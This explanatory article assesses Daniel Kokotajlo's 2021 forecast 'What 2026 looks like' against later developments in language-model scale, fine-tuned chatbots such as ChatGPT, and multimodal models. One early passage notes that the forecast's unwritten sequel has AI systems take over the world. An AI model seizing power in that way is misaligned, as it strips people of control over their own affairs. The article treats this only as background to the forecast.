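# Chatbots, model scaling and multimodality in the 2021 forecast "What 2026 looks like", and what followed

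## The forecast and the state of AI in August 2021

*What 2026 looks like*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a forecast of how artificial intelligence would develop from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, almost sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The forecast is a story told in the present tense, in which the large language models of the early 2020s, programs that learn to write by predicting text, grow bigger and learn to work with images and video as well. Chatbots cause a surge of excitement, which fades in 2024 and returns in 2026. Economic growth continues much as before. Kokotajlo also wrote about propaganda, chip factories and chatbots that talk about their feelings, but the claims about models, chatbots and growth are easier to check against published data.

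### How Kokotajlo wrote it

In a short biography, Kokotajlo says he left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies, among other things, how conflicts between AI systems might arise. The Center's staff page lists him as a former lead researcher. He was working there when he wrote the forecast in August 2021, so he was writing about the large AI companies from outside. OpenAI hired him in 2022. He left in 2024, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI, and now runs the AI Futures Project, which published the better-known scenario *AI 2027*.

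Kokotajlo wrote the forecast for a workshop he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to spend 25 and 26 June online writing "vignettes", plausible histories of the future with AI in them. Participants would then read each other's stories, criticise the implausible parts (for example, whether the US government would really stand by at that point), revise the stories and repeat the process. The first purpose that AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists for collecting such stories is to check that abstract views about the future of AI have at least one believable concrete version.

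Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and repeated the process. He argued that most stories are written the other way, with the author picking an ending and arranging events to reach it. In a later interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, where he also graded the forecast, he described his reasoning as a series of obvious next steps. Once a model predicts text well, somebody will train it further to produce text that people want, which gives a chatbot. Then somebody will let it write notes to itself while working out an answer. Next, several copies will call on one another and check each other's work, in arrangements the forecast calls "bureaucracies".

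The weakness of the method is that errors accumulate. If five yearly guesses each have a 50% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 3% of the time. Kokotajlo knew this, and wrote that he had made up many details, that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible, and that he fully expected the real world to diverge from his quickly. He challenged anyone who held that against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, drew up rival predictions, but as a list rather than a story. When Kokotajlo shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day, it had its original title, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. "Median" there can only mean something like the middle of the range he thought possible, since nobody can rank whole histories in order.

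*What 2026 looks like* stops at 2026 because Kokotajlo found the next year, in which AI systems take over the world, hard to write and never finished it. He explained this in a comment he added under the forecast after ChatGPT came out, where he also said that his median date for advanced AI had been around 2029 when he wrote it. The forecast's calm account of 2026, in which AI leaves economic growth unchanged, therefore describes the last ordinary year before the takeover. He complained that readers who expected AI to take decades had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading.

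### GPT-3 and the arithmetic of training

The forecast opens with the words "GPT-3 is finally obsolete". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a neural network learns, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The first models of this kind, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters, and the largest before GPT-3 had 17 billion.

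A model of this kind takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In models that handle other media, a token can also be a patch of an image or a slice of sound, converted to the same format. During pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters a little to make the right token more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix, pages that Reddit users had linked to made up another 22%, and books and Wikipedia made up most of the rest.

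From these two numbers one can work out the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that the training took. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the reasoning. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. To learn from the token, the training program must then work backwards through the network and calculate how the error would change with every parameter and every intermediate result, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so four operations more. With N parameters and D tokens, the total C is

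C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues used a slightly more exact parameter count and got 3.14 × 10^23. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would take ten years to do this many. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it usually accounts for less than a tenth of the computation in models like these. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) still uses the formula as the common approximation and notes that, for a fixed amount of compute, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens.

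GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. For such a model, N in the formula counts only the parameters used on a given token. If a mixture-of-experts model has a trillion parameters and uses a tenth of them on each token, training it takes about as much compute per token as training a dense model with 100 billion. Google had already passed a trillion parameters in January 2021 with Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. A prediction about "model size" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of model it covers.

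People wanted bigger models mostly because of what Kaplan and colleagues had found by training many small ones. The pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 5%, but the trend held over several orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into parameters. In their fits, the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data to the power 0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model would be more than five times as large and trained on not quite twice the text. This was still the standard advice in August 2021, which largely explains why a forecaster would measure progress in parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study overturned it in 2022.

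### What the models of 2021 could do

GPT-3 only predicted text and had no built-in format for a conversation or a user's question. Brown and colleagues chose not to fine-tune it, which would have meant further training on examples of a particular task, typically thousands or more, because they wanted to see what users could do with the prompt alone. Someone who wanted a translation typed a few English sentences with their French versions, added one more English sentence, and let the model continue the pattern. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64% correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71% with a batch of them, more than the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. On Natural Questions, which tests finer points of knowledge, it reached 30%, against 37% for a fine-tuned model a fraction of its size. It could take in only 2,048 tokens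 at once, a few pages of text. "Prompt programming", which the forecast mentions several times, meant choosing the text for such a model to continue so that its output was useful.

Other models handled images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) presented OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with their captions. CLIP has two halves, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. In training, it received 32,768 image-caption pairs at a time and had to pick out the true pairs from roughly one billion possible combinations. It learned to do this by making the two lists of each true pair more similar and those of all other combinations less similar. The trained model could sort pictures into categories that nobody had trained it on. A user wrote out the category names as captions,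 and CLIP picked the one that came closest to the picture. On ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, it matched the accuracy of a well-known earlier network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which that network had learned. CLIP could only match images with texts, so it could not write a description of a picture or answer a question about one.

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to write the caption, but gave up because it learned too slowly for the compute it used. This is relevant to the forecast, which describes the models of 2022 as "gigantic multimodal transformers". A multimodal model takes in or produces more than text, and the transformer is the network design behind GPT-3. In 2021 the two abilities existed in separate systems, and CLIP's text half was tiny by comparison, with 63 million parameters in its basic version.

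OpenAI had two more such specialized models. The first DALL-E, from January 2021, produced images from written descriptions. It was a smaller version of GPT-3 that treated the caption and the picture as a single sequence of tokens, which showed that the same method used to predict text could also generate images. Codex, which OpenAI described in July 2021, was a GPT model trained further on public code, and it wrote short programs on request. It already powered GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which made it the best evidence at the time that fine-tuning could turn a general text predictor into a product.

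Chatbots were a modest business with little connection to the other developments in this section. Kokotajlo had not looked up the market before he posted *What 2026 looks like*. A day later he edited the post to add figures of 10 million active users in China, sales there of $420 million a year, or $42 per user, and a worldwide market of about $2 billion a year. In a further edit he pointed to XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot that came out of Microsoft. The article he used for the worldwide figure included a growth forecast of around 30% a year, and Kokotajlo predicted faster growth. At 30% a year the market would have reached about $7.4 billion in 2026, which is a threshold for testing his prediction. It is a rough one because he defined neither a chatbot nor an active user, and he took the figures from whatever articles he had found that day.

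### The claims, year by year

The table sets out the forecast's claims about each thread. Words in quotation marks are Kokotajlo's. GDP (gross domestic product) is the total output of an economy.

| Year | Model size and training | Multimodality | Chatbots and hype | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Leading models are "similar in size to GPT-3" but learn from better data | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models that learn from images and video, "maybe audio too" | Fine-tuned chatbots are "fun to talk to but erratic"; people pay for them; "The hype is building" | No claim about growth |
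| 2023 | The biggest have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train | The same kind of model, only bigger | "The hype is insane now"; venture capital floods into apps, most of which don't work yet | Revenue pays back training costs within about a year |
| 2024 | Nothing substantially bigger; the largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Multimodal models are the norm, but poor at acting on their own | Hype "begins to fade"; chatbots have won most of the users they will get, and growth slows | Any effect on GDP is "too small to detect, at least for now" |
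| 2025 | Models are "trillions of parameters big already"; the interest shifts to letting them run longer before they answer | A multimodal model becomes one part of a system that plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | A million players take up Diplomacy for its "conversations with a point" | No claim about growth |
| 2026 | Bigger models train for longer, on more games | A companion plays video games with its user and chats about them | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned"; hundreds of millions talk to chatbots regularly; hype grows again | The stock market is "going crazy", but world GDP growth has not sped up |

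Some of the forecast's claims are easier to test than others. The half a trillion parameters, the 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the hundreds of millions of users are measurable quantities, whereas "hype" has no unit. The statements about GDP are at least definite enough to be wrong. In explaining why he wrote the forecast, Kokotajlo quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who had wished for a story that gave the world's GDP in every year. Kokotajlo gave no GDP figures, only the assertion that AI has not visibly moved GDP.

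Kokotajlo added two of the more testable lines, the figure for the largest training run and a line on GDP, the day after posting, in response to a comment from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. A one-day delay doesn't count against these predictions, but the late addition may explain why the compute figure fits badly with the rest of the forecast. By the formula above, 5 × 10^25 FLOP is about 160 times the compute of GPT-3. To use that much, a dense model with half a trillion parameters would have to train on some 17 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Images and video could supply that many tokens. But somebody who followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues in 2021 would have spent the same compute on a model of about seven trillion parameters and little more than a trillion tokens.

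The forecast's model sizes also seem inconsistent. The biggest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and nothing much bigger appears in 2024, yet by 2025 they are "trillions of parameters big already". According to the post's fourth footnote, the 2023 figure counts only dense parameters, so both figures could hold if the 2025 one included mixture-of-experts models. But what Kokotajlo told Collier suggests a simpler explanation. He got the "trillions" by extending the growth trends in the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a long forecast of AI timelines in 2020. He also used her estimates of falling costs, but assumed that hardware and methods would improve about 50% faster than she expected in the near term and that companies would be somewhat less willing to spend. On his numbers, a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million in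 2025.

### The rumour of a 32-trillion-parameter GPT-4

An exchange in the comments best shows how cautious the forecast was about model size. According to a rumour at the time, GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would have 32 trillion parameters. If true, this would have made the forecast's figure of half a trillion in 2023 look absurdly low. Kokotajlo replied that he expected a marked slowdown in the growth of dense models.

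Dense language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 175 billion in about two years, a factor of 1,750. Going from GPT-3 to 32 trillion parameters would take a further factor of 183, so anyone who extended this trend would have found the rumour easy to believe. Kokotajlo forecast much slower growth, with less than a threefold increase over GPT-3 in the three years to 2023.

The compute required supported his position. If the rumoured model had been dense and OpenAI had trained it on no more text than GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 32 trillion × 300 billion, or about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is already a little above what Kokotajlo allowed for the largest run in the world in 2024. In his story, a model with a small fraction of those parameters takes a year to train and uses a significant share of the chips that NVIDIA, the main supplier, can make. The word "dense" in his reply matters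 because a mixture-of-experts model could have reached 32 trillion parameters with far less compute.

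## 2022: fine-tuned chatbots and the release of ChatGPT

Kokotajlo expected that in 2022 companies would get more out of models the size of GPT-3, partly by routinely fine-tuning them to answer questions correctly or hold an engaging conversation. Intellectuals would consider the resulting chatbots shallow. The chatbots would have a few applications, none very important, but people would pay for them because they were fun. He also wrote that the models of 2022 would "make GPT-3 look like GPT-1", OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018.

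### How a text predictor becomes a chatbot

A pretrained model continues a text the way similar texts usually continue, which is often not what the user wanted. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it responded with three more writing assignments. To address this, they trained GPT-3 further in three steps and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI later used almost the same steps for ChatGPT.

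In the first step, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote examples of good answers to some 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, much as in pretraining.

The second step collects judgements. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so a single sitting yields a lot of data. OpenAI used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. Training adjusts the reward model until the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

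P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Whenever the contractor preferred A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, and the change is larger the higher B had scored relative to A. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no reward model could have predicted their choices perfectly.

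The third step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model from the first step answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. The model can drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model moved away from its first-step version. They also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because without it the model got worse at several standard tests.

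The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers included invented information 21% of the time and GPT-3's 41%. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, this kind of training was a better investment than a larger model.

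A separate group of contractors, who had not supplied any training data, favoured InstructGPT about as strongly as the raters who had. A more serious limit is that tuning made the small model better at giving people what they asked for without adding to its knowledge of the world. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. Even the largest InstructGPT could be misled by a nonsensical question. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated the answer that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

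Kokotajlo was right about fine-tuning, though this was one of his safer predictions. OpenAI researchers had used human rankings to train models to summarise text in 2019 and 2020, so it was reasonable to expect them to try the method on other tasks. It would have been much harder to guess that tuning could outweigh a hundredfold difference in model size.

### LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI

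Google used human judgements without reinforcement learning. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a model with 137 billion parameters, trained on public dialogues and web pages. Paid workers held 6,400 conversations with it, and other workers marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Sensibleness alone was a poor guide, since a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it. Google used the workers' labels to train LaMDA to judge candidate replies. The model drafted several, discarded any that looked unsafe and picked the best of the rest.

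Most people first heard of LaMDA in June 2022, before Google had released it to the public. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who worked on it, said the chatbot thought and felt like a human child, as Prater (2022) reported in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*. Google put him on paid leave, saying he had leaked confidential information and taken provocative steps such as trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot.

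Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that researchers almost unanimously thought Lemoine was wrong. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, called the idea "nonsense on stilts" and argued that such systems only reproduce patterns in human writing. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to the dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Kokotajlo's line about intellectuals matched this reaction very closely, although there were exceptions, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had suggested in February that the largest models might be "slightly conscious".

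Meta released its chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the public on 5 August. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter dialogue model with internet access and a long-term memory, which would keep learning from its conversations. Users had to be over 18 and accept that the demo was for "research and entertainment purposes only" (Meta AI, 2022). When journalists asked it about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, it told one of them, "His company exploits people for money and he doesn't care" (The Conversation, *Meta’s AI chatbot hates Mark Zuckerberg*). It also claimed that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic stereotypes (Information Age, *Meta director calls new chatbot painful*). Meta, which had collected 70,000 conversations within days, defended the release and kept the demo running. The forecast's description of chatbots as "fun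 to talk to but erratic" fits BlenderBot 3 well.

Character.AI opened to the public in September. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on LaMDA at Google. Users talked to imitations of celebrities and fictional figures, or to characters they had made up, and many came for the conversation itself. Character.AI is probably the closest match to the product Kokotajlo had imagined.

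### Galactica and ChatGPT

On 15 November Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained it for more than four passes over 106 billion tokens, most of them from 48 million scientific papers. For 120 billion parameters and 450 billion tokens of training, the formula from the previous section gives about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the figure for GPT-3. But Galactica solved 20% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5% for GPT-3. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation that models about the size of GPT-3 would be trained on better data.

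Meta took Galactica's public demo down on 17 November. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* reported that users had found it inventing papers and attributing them to real scientists. Two academics asked it to explain ideas from their own fields, and wrote in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that it used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms. They concluded that only somebody who already knew the subject could use it safely.

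OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview". It was a fine-tuned version of a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), the training followed InstructGPT's, with new data in the form of conversations. Human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of the dialogue, and ranked alternative replies. OpenAI compared the two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then answered the question as a hypothetical.

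Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 5 December that ChatGPT had passed a million users. ChatGPT also made things up, and within a week of its launch Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with it because too many looked plausible but were wrong. Scientists had made much the same complaint about Galactica, but ChatGPT stayed online and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

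ChatGPT succeeded where Galactica had failed two weeks earlier. Unlike ChatGPT, Galactica had not been trained with human feedback. Taylor and colleagues had mixed some questions and answers into its pretraining data and named instruction tuning as useful follow-up work. Ross Taylor, who led the research, later wrote that an overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks", in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced. ChatGPT would write a poem about a sad goldfish if asked for one. Galactica would fail unless the user laid out the request as the heading of an article, according to Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*.

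Taylor himself doubts that human feedback would have saved Galactica. In the interview with Lambert, he argued that people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election, and that a company with a better reputation was always going to start the boom in language models. Joelle Pineau, a head of AI research at Meta, instead blamed people's expectations. She told VentureBeat in *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica made up less than other models, but that people mistook a research project for a product that would write their papers.

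Pineau's explanation of Galactica's failure seems better, because Meta had advertised Galactica for scientific work, where an invented reference does far more harm than in a chat. Warnings made little difference, since the Galactica demo carried four disclaimers about made-up content and OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers. Taylor added that his team had made the demo's output more random to improve the prose, which made the citations worse.

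Modest expectations cannot explain ChatGPT's success, because Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as entertainment, and people laughed at it for a few days and moved on. A more likely reason is that ChatGPT did things people already wanted done. Ouyang and colleagues found that only 8% of the requests customers had typed into OpenAI's test page were for chat. About 46% were for a piece of writing, and many of the others were for answers to questions, ideas or rewritten text. ChatGPT did all of this in conversation, so anybody could use it without learning how to write a prompt. Meta's reputation may well have made its own launches harder, but a comparison of only two companies can't show by how much.

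### Paying for fun, and the hype

This also counts against Kokotajlo's claim that people would pay for chatbots because they were fun. The claim was right about companion chatbots but not about the whole market. Replika, a companion app, had been selling subscriptions for years, with a romantic partner among the paid features. Character.AI was fun too, but both it and ChatGPT were free in 2022 and introduced subscriptions in 2023. People who paid for language models in 2022 often did so for help with work. GitHub, for example, began charging $10 a month for Copilot in June.

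He was closer to right when he wrote that chatbots had few important uses. This was clearly true of LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI until the end of November. ChatGPT made the claim doubtful within days of its release. The first example in OpenAI's launch post showed a user asking for help with faulty code.

"The hype is building" is vague enough that almost any year of growing interest would satisfy it. Still, most of the excitement about chatbots came in December. Taylor recalled that while his team was building Galactica, everyone around them was talking about Web 3.0, the idea of rebuilding the internet on blockchains. LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 had each been in the news briefly, mostly as a curiosity or an embarrassment. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT five weeks later, a reader checking the forecast at the end of 2022 would probably have judged "The hype is building" premature.

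*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) counts seven of nine predictions for 2022 as fully correct, one as partly correct and one as wrong. The grader spent about an hour on three years of predictions and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact tally deserves little weight.

### Did the models of 2022 make GPT-3 look like GPT-1?

Users had to fine-tune GPT-1 separately for each task, but GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times larger, needed only a prompt. Kokotajlo was therefore predicting a second improvement of that kind in two years, without a much larger model.

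Judging by the preferences of OpenAI's raters, the leap was at least partly real. Tuning was worth more than a hundredfold increase in parameters, and perhaps much more, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model was the smallest that Ouyang and colleagues tuned. To ordinary users, the change may have felt as big as the one from GPT-1, because a plain request now worked where GPT-3 had needed a carefully built prompt. But giving GPT-3 a good prompt had already closed part of the gap, reducing the raters' preference for the tuned model from 85% to 71%.

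Progress in knowledge and reasoning was much less even. In a comparison by Taylor and colleagues, PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters that Google published in 2022, solved 9% of the MATH problems. This was not much better than the 5% solved by GPT-3, which was a third of the size. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, solved 34%. Specialised training data could greatly improve a model's performance in one subject, but no 2022 model was far better than GPT-3 in every subject.

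Kokotajlo also gave two reasons for the leap: fine-tuning, and pretraining on images and video as well as text. The chatbots of 2022 improved mainly because of fine-tuning. Pretraining on images and video played no part in ChatGPT, the most successful of them, since it could read and write only text at its launch.

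## 2022 to 2026: models that handle images, sound and video

In Kokotajlo's story, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models about the size of GPT-3 by 2022, trained on images and video and perhaps sound. Models trained on images existed in 2022, but most were smaller than he expected and the public couldn't use them. There is much less evidence for his view that training on images and video would make language models far more capable in general.

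### Flamingo: adding images to a finished language model

DeepMind came closest to the forecast's description with Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), a model that takes in text mixed with images or short videos and replies in text. It has 80 billion parameters, a little under half as many as GPT-3. DeepMind built it by connecting a vision encoder, an image network it had trained in the same way as CLIP, to its existing language model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. DeepMind froze both networks, so that further training could not change them, and trained only the new parts that connect them.

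The vision encoder first turns an image into a grid of numbers that describe what is where. For a video, it does this with one frame per second. A small network then condenses the grid into 64 visual tokens, however large the picture or long the video. Between the layers of the language model, DeepMind inserted new layers in which each text token can draw on the visual tokens of the image just before it. Untrained layers in the middle of a finished model would normally ruin its output, so each new layer adds its result v to the model's internal state h through a gate:

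h + tanh(α) × v

The number α starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so at first Flamingo produces exactly what Chinchilla would. As training moves α away from zero, the images begin to influence the text.

DeepMind trained these connecting parts to predict the text on 43 million web pages with pictures, the captions of about 2.1 billion images and the descriptions of 27 million short videos. As with GPT-3, a user could put examples in the prompt, in this case pictures with questions and answers. With 32 such examples, the model beat the best fine-tuned systems on six of 16 tests. On a common test of questions about photographs, however, it scored 68%, compared with 80% for a system trained on 444,000 examples.

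This design could not have produced the improvement that Kokotajlo expected. Flamingo's training did not change Chinchilla's parameters, so the language model itself learned nothing from the images.

### One network for every kind of token

A few weeks later, DeepMind presented Gato in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Gato is a single network that turns words, pieces of images, button presses and robot arm movements into one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and with the same parameters it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. But Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. According to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), it did worse than specialised programs on tasks such as games, and its input was too short to hold examples of a new task, so it had to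 be fine-tuned to learn one.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, used a more recent version of this design. A picture is cut into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. A single layer multiplies the pixel values in each square by learned weights to produce a list of numbers as long as the list that represents a word. The same layers then process both squares and words. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, about as many as 750 words of English, whereas Flamingo would reduce it to 64.

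Engineers call a model "natively" multimodal if it learns from text and other media together from the start. The main argument for this approach is that a vision encoder and a language model trained separately, on different data and for different purposes, may never work well together. The argument against it is mostly financial, since a company that already has a good language model can add a vision encoder at a small fraction of the cost of starting again. In 2025 Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models of various designs and found no inherent advantage in a separate encoder. At small sizes, models without one did better. Wu and colleagues still described the attached encoder as the dominant approach in 2026.

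### Which companies had such a model in 2022?

By the end of 2022, all four companies had a model that had learned from images. DeepMind had Flamingo and Gato. Meta (formerly Facebook) had published CM3, which had up to 13 billion parameters and learned from web pages and their images. Google's PaLI had 17 billion parameters and answered questions about images in many languages. OpenAI had GPT-4 but had not announced it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a biology exam score for a version from 16 December 2022, and OpenAI later said that it had also finished training the version with image input in 2022.

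Kokotajlo was therefore right about the companies, which was not obvious in August 2021. He was too optimistic about the models' size. CM3 and PaLI had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, and OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size. Among these language models, only Flamingo could process video, and none could process sound. The public got image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022, but these were separate programs that couldn't hold a conversation or answer a question about a picture.

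### GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that accepts images and text and writes text. In one demonstration, it explained why a photo of a phone with a bulky monitor plug in its charging port was funny. For about six months, OpenAI made image input available only in an app that helps blind people. It began to offer the feature to paying ChatGPT users in late September.

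GPT-4 still handled text much better than images. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) tested it on a national exam in which 43% of the maths questions depend on a picture. On the 2023 maths exam, it scored 55% without the pictures, 66% with them, and 75% when a written description replaced each picture. On the 2022 exam, it did equally well with pictures and descriptions. The gap between 66% and 75% is only four questions, so the ranking is uncertain, but a model with good vision should gain more from a diagram than from a written description of it.

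Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, having trained it from the start on text, images, sound and video. This made Gemini the first leading model to match everything in Kokotajlo's description, about a year later than he had forecast. For the launch video, Google gave the model still pictures and typed prompts, but the video seemed to show Gemini talking with a person about a drawing as it took shape.

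OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature had used three models in a row, one to turn speech into text, one to write the answer and one to read it aloud. The middle model never received the speaker's tone of voice, and when GPT-4 wrote the answer, a reply took more than five seconds on average. GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in one network, and OpenAI reported that it replied in about a third of a second on average. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that multimodal models would be the norm in 2024.

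"What 2026 looks like" dealt mainly with models that learn from images and video, not models that make them. In March 2025, Google and OpenAI both let their chat models produce pictures directly. Until then, ChatGPT had written a description and sent it to a separate model, DALL-E 3, a step that often lost details. Once GPT-4o made the pictures itself, users could upload a photo and ask for changes in ordinary language. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both from 2025, made short video clips with matching sound, but they were separate from the companies' chat models.

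OpenAI has since partly returned to dividing the work between models. In July 2026 it added a new voice system to ChatGPT. Sweezy (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, described the system as an end to "walkie-talkie" delays. The voice model can pass harder questions to other models and tools, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. This is probably a compromise between speed and quality, since a spoken reply has to begin almost at once, while the best answers in 2026 come from models that work on a problem for much longer.

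### Does learning from images make a model better with text?

Kokotajlo had expected pretraining on images and video to account for part of the leap over GPT-3. The exam results in GPT-4's technical report seem at first to test this. They include 34 scores each for GPT-4 and a version called "GPT-4 (no vision)". The two versions scored the same in 25 cases, and the version with vision did better in seven and worse in two. The improvement over GPT-3.5 was much larger. On the US bar exam, both versions of GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of candidates, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%.

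However, this comparison mainly shows how much seeing an exam's pictures helps. When OpenAI tested a model without vision, it replaced each picture with a meaningless file name. Many of the ties were unavoidable, because some exams had no pictures in their multiple-choice sections. For written-answer questions, OpenAI described the pictures in words, ran GPT-4 once and used the result in both columns. Some of the differences are probably due to chance. On two American maths contests that give six points for a correct answer, the version with vision scored six points lower on one and twelve points higher on the other.

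*The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) describes "GPT-4 (no vision)" as the text-only version of the model. OpenAI published nothing about the training data for either version, so even if it did train them differently, their scores can't isolate the effect of images. Wu, Wang and colleagues found in *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) that the version with vision did worse than ordinary GPT-4 at understanding language. The whole study used 656 hand-made test questions, and the two versions may also have had different fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence that images did harm and no evidence of a large benefit.

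A proper test requires training the same model twice on the same text, once with images and once without. Several groups did this in 2026, though with models far smaller than the leading ones. The Tencent study used models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, trained on 250 billion text tokens and as many as 75 billion image tokens. Average scores on 16 text tests hardly changed. But models trained on images did better at spatial reasoning questions that described a maze or a map in words, and their lead grew with model size.

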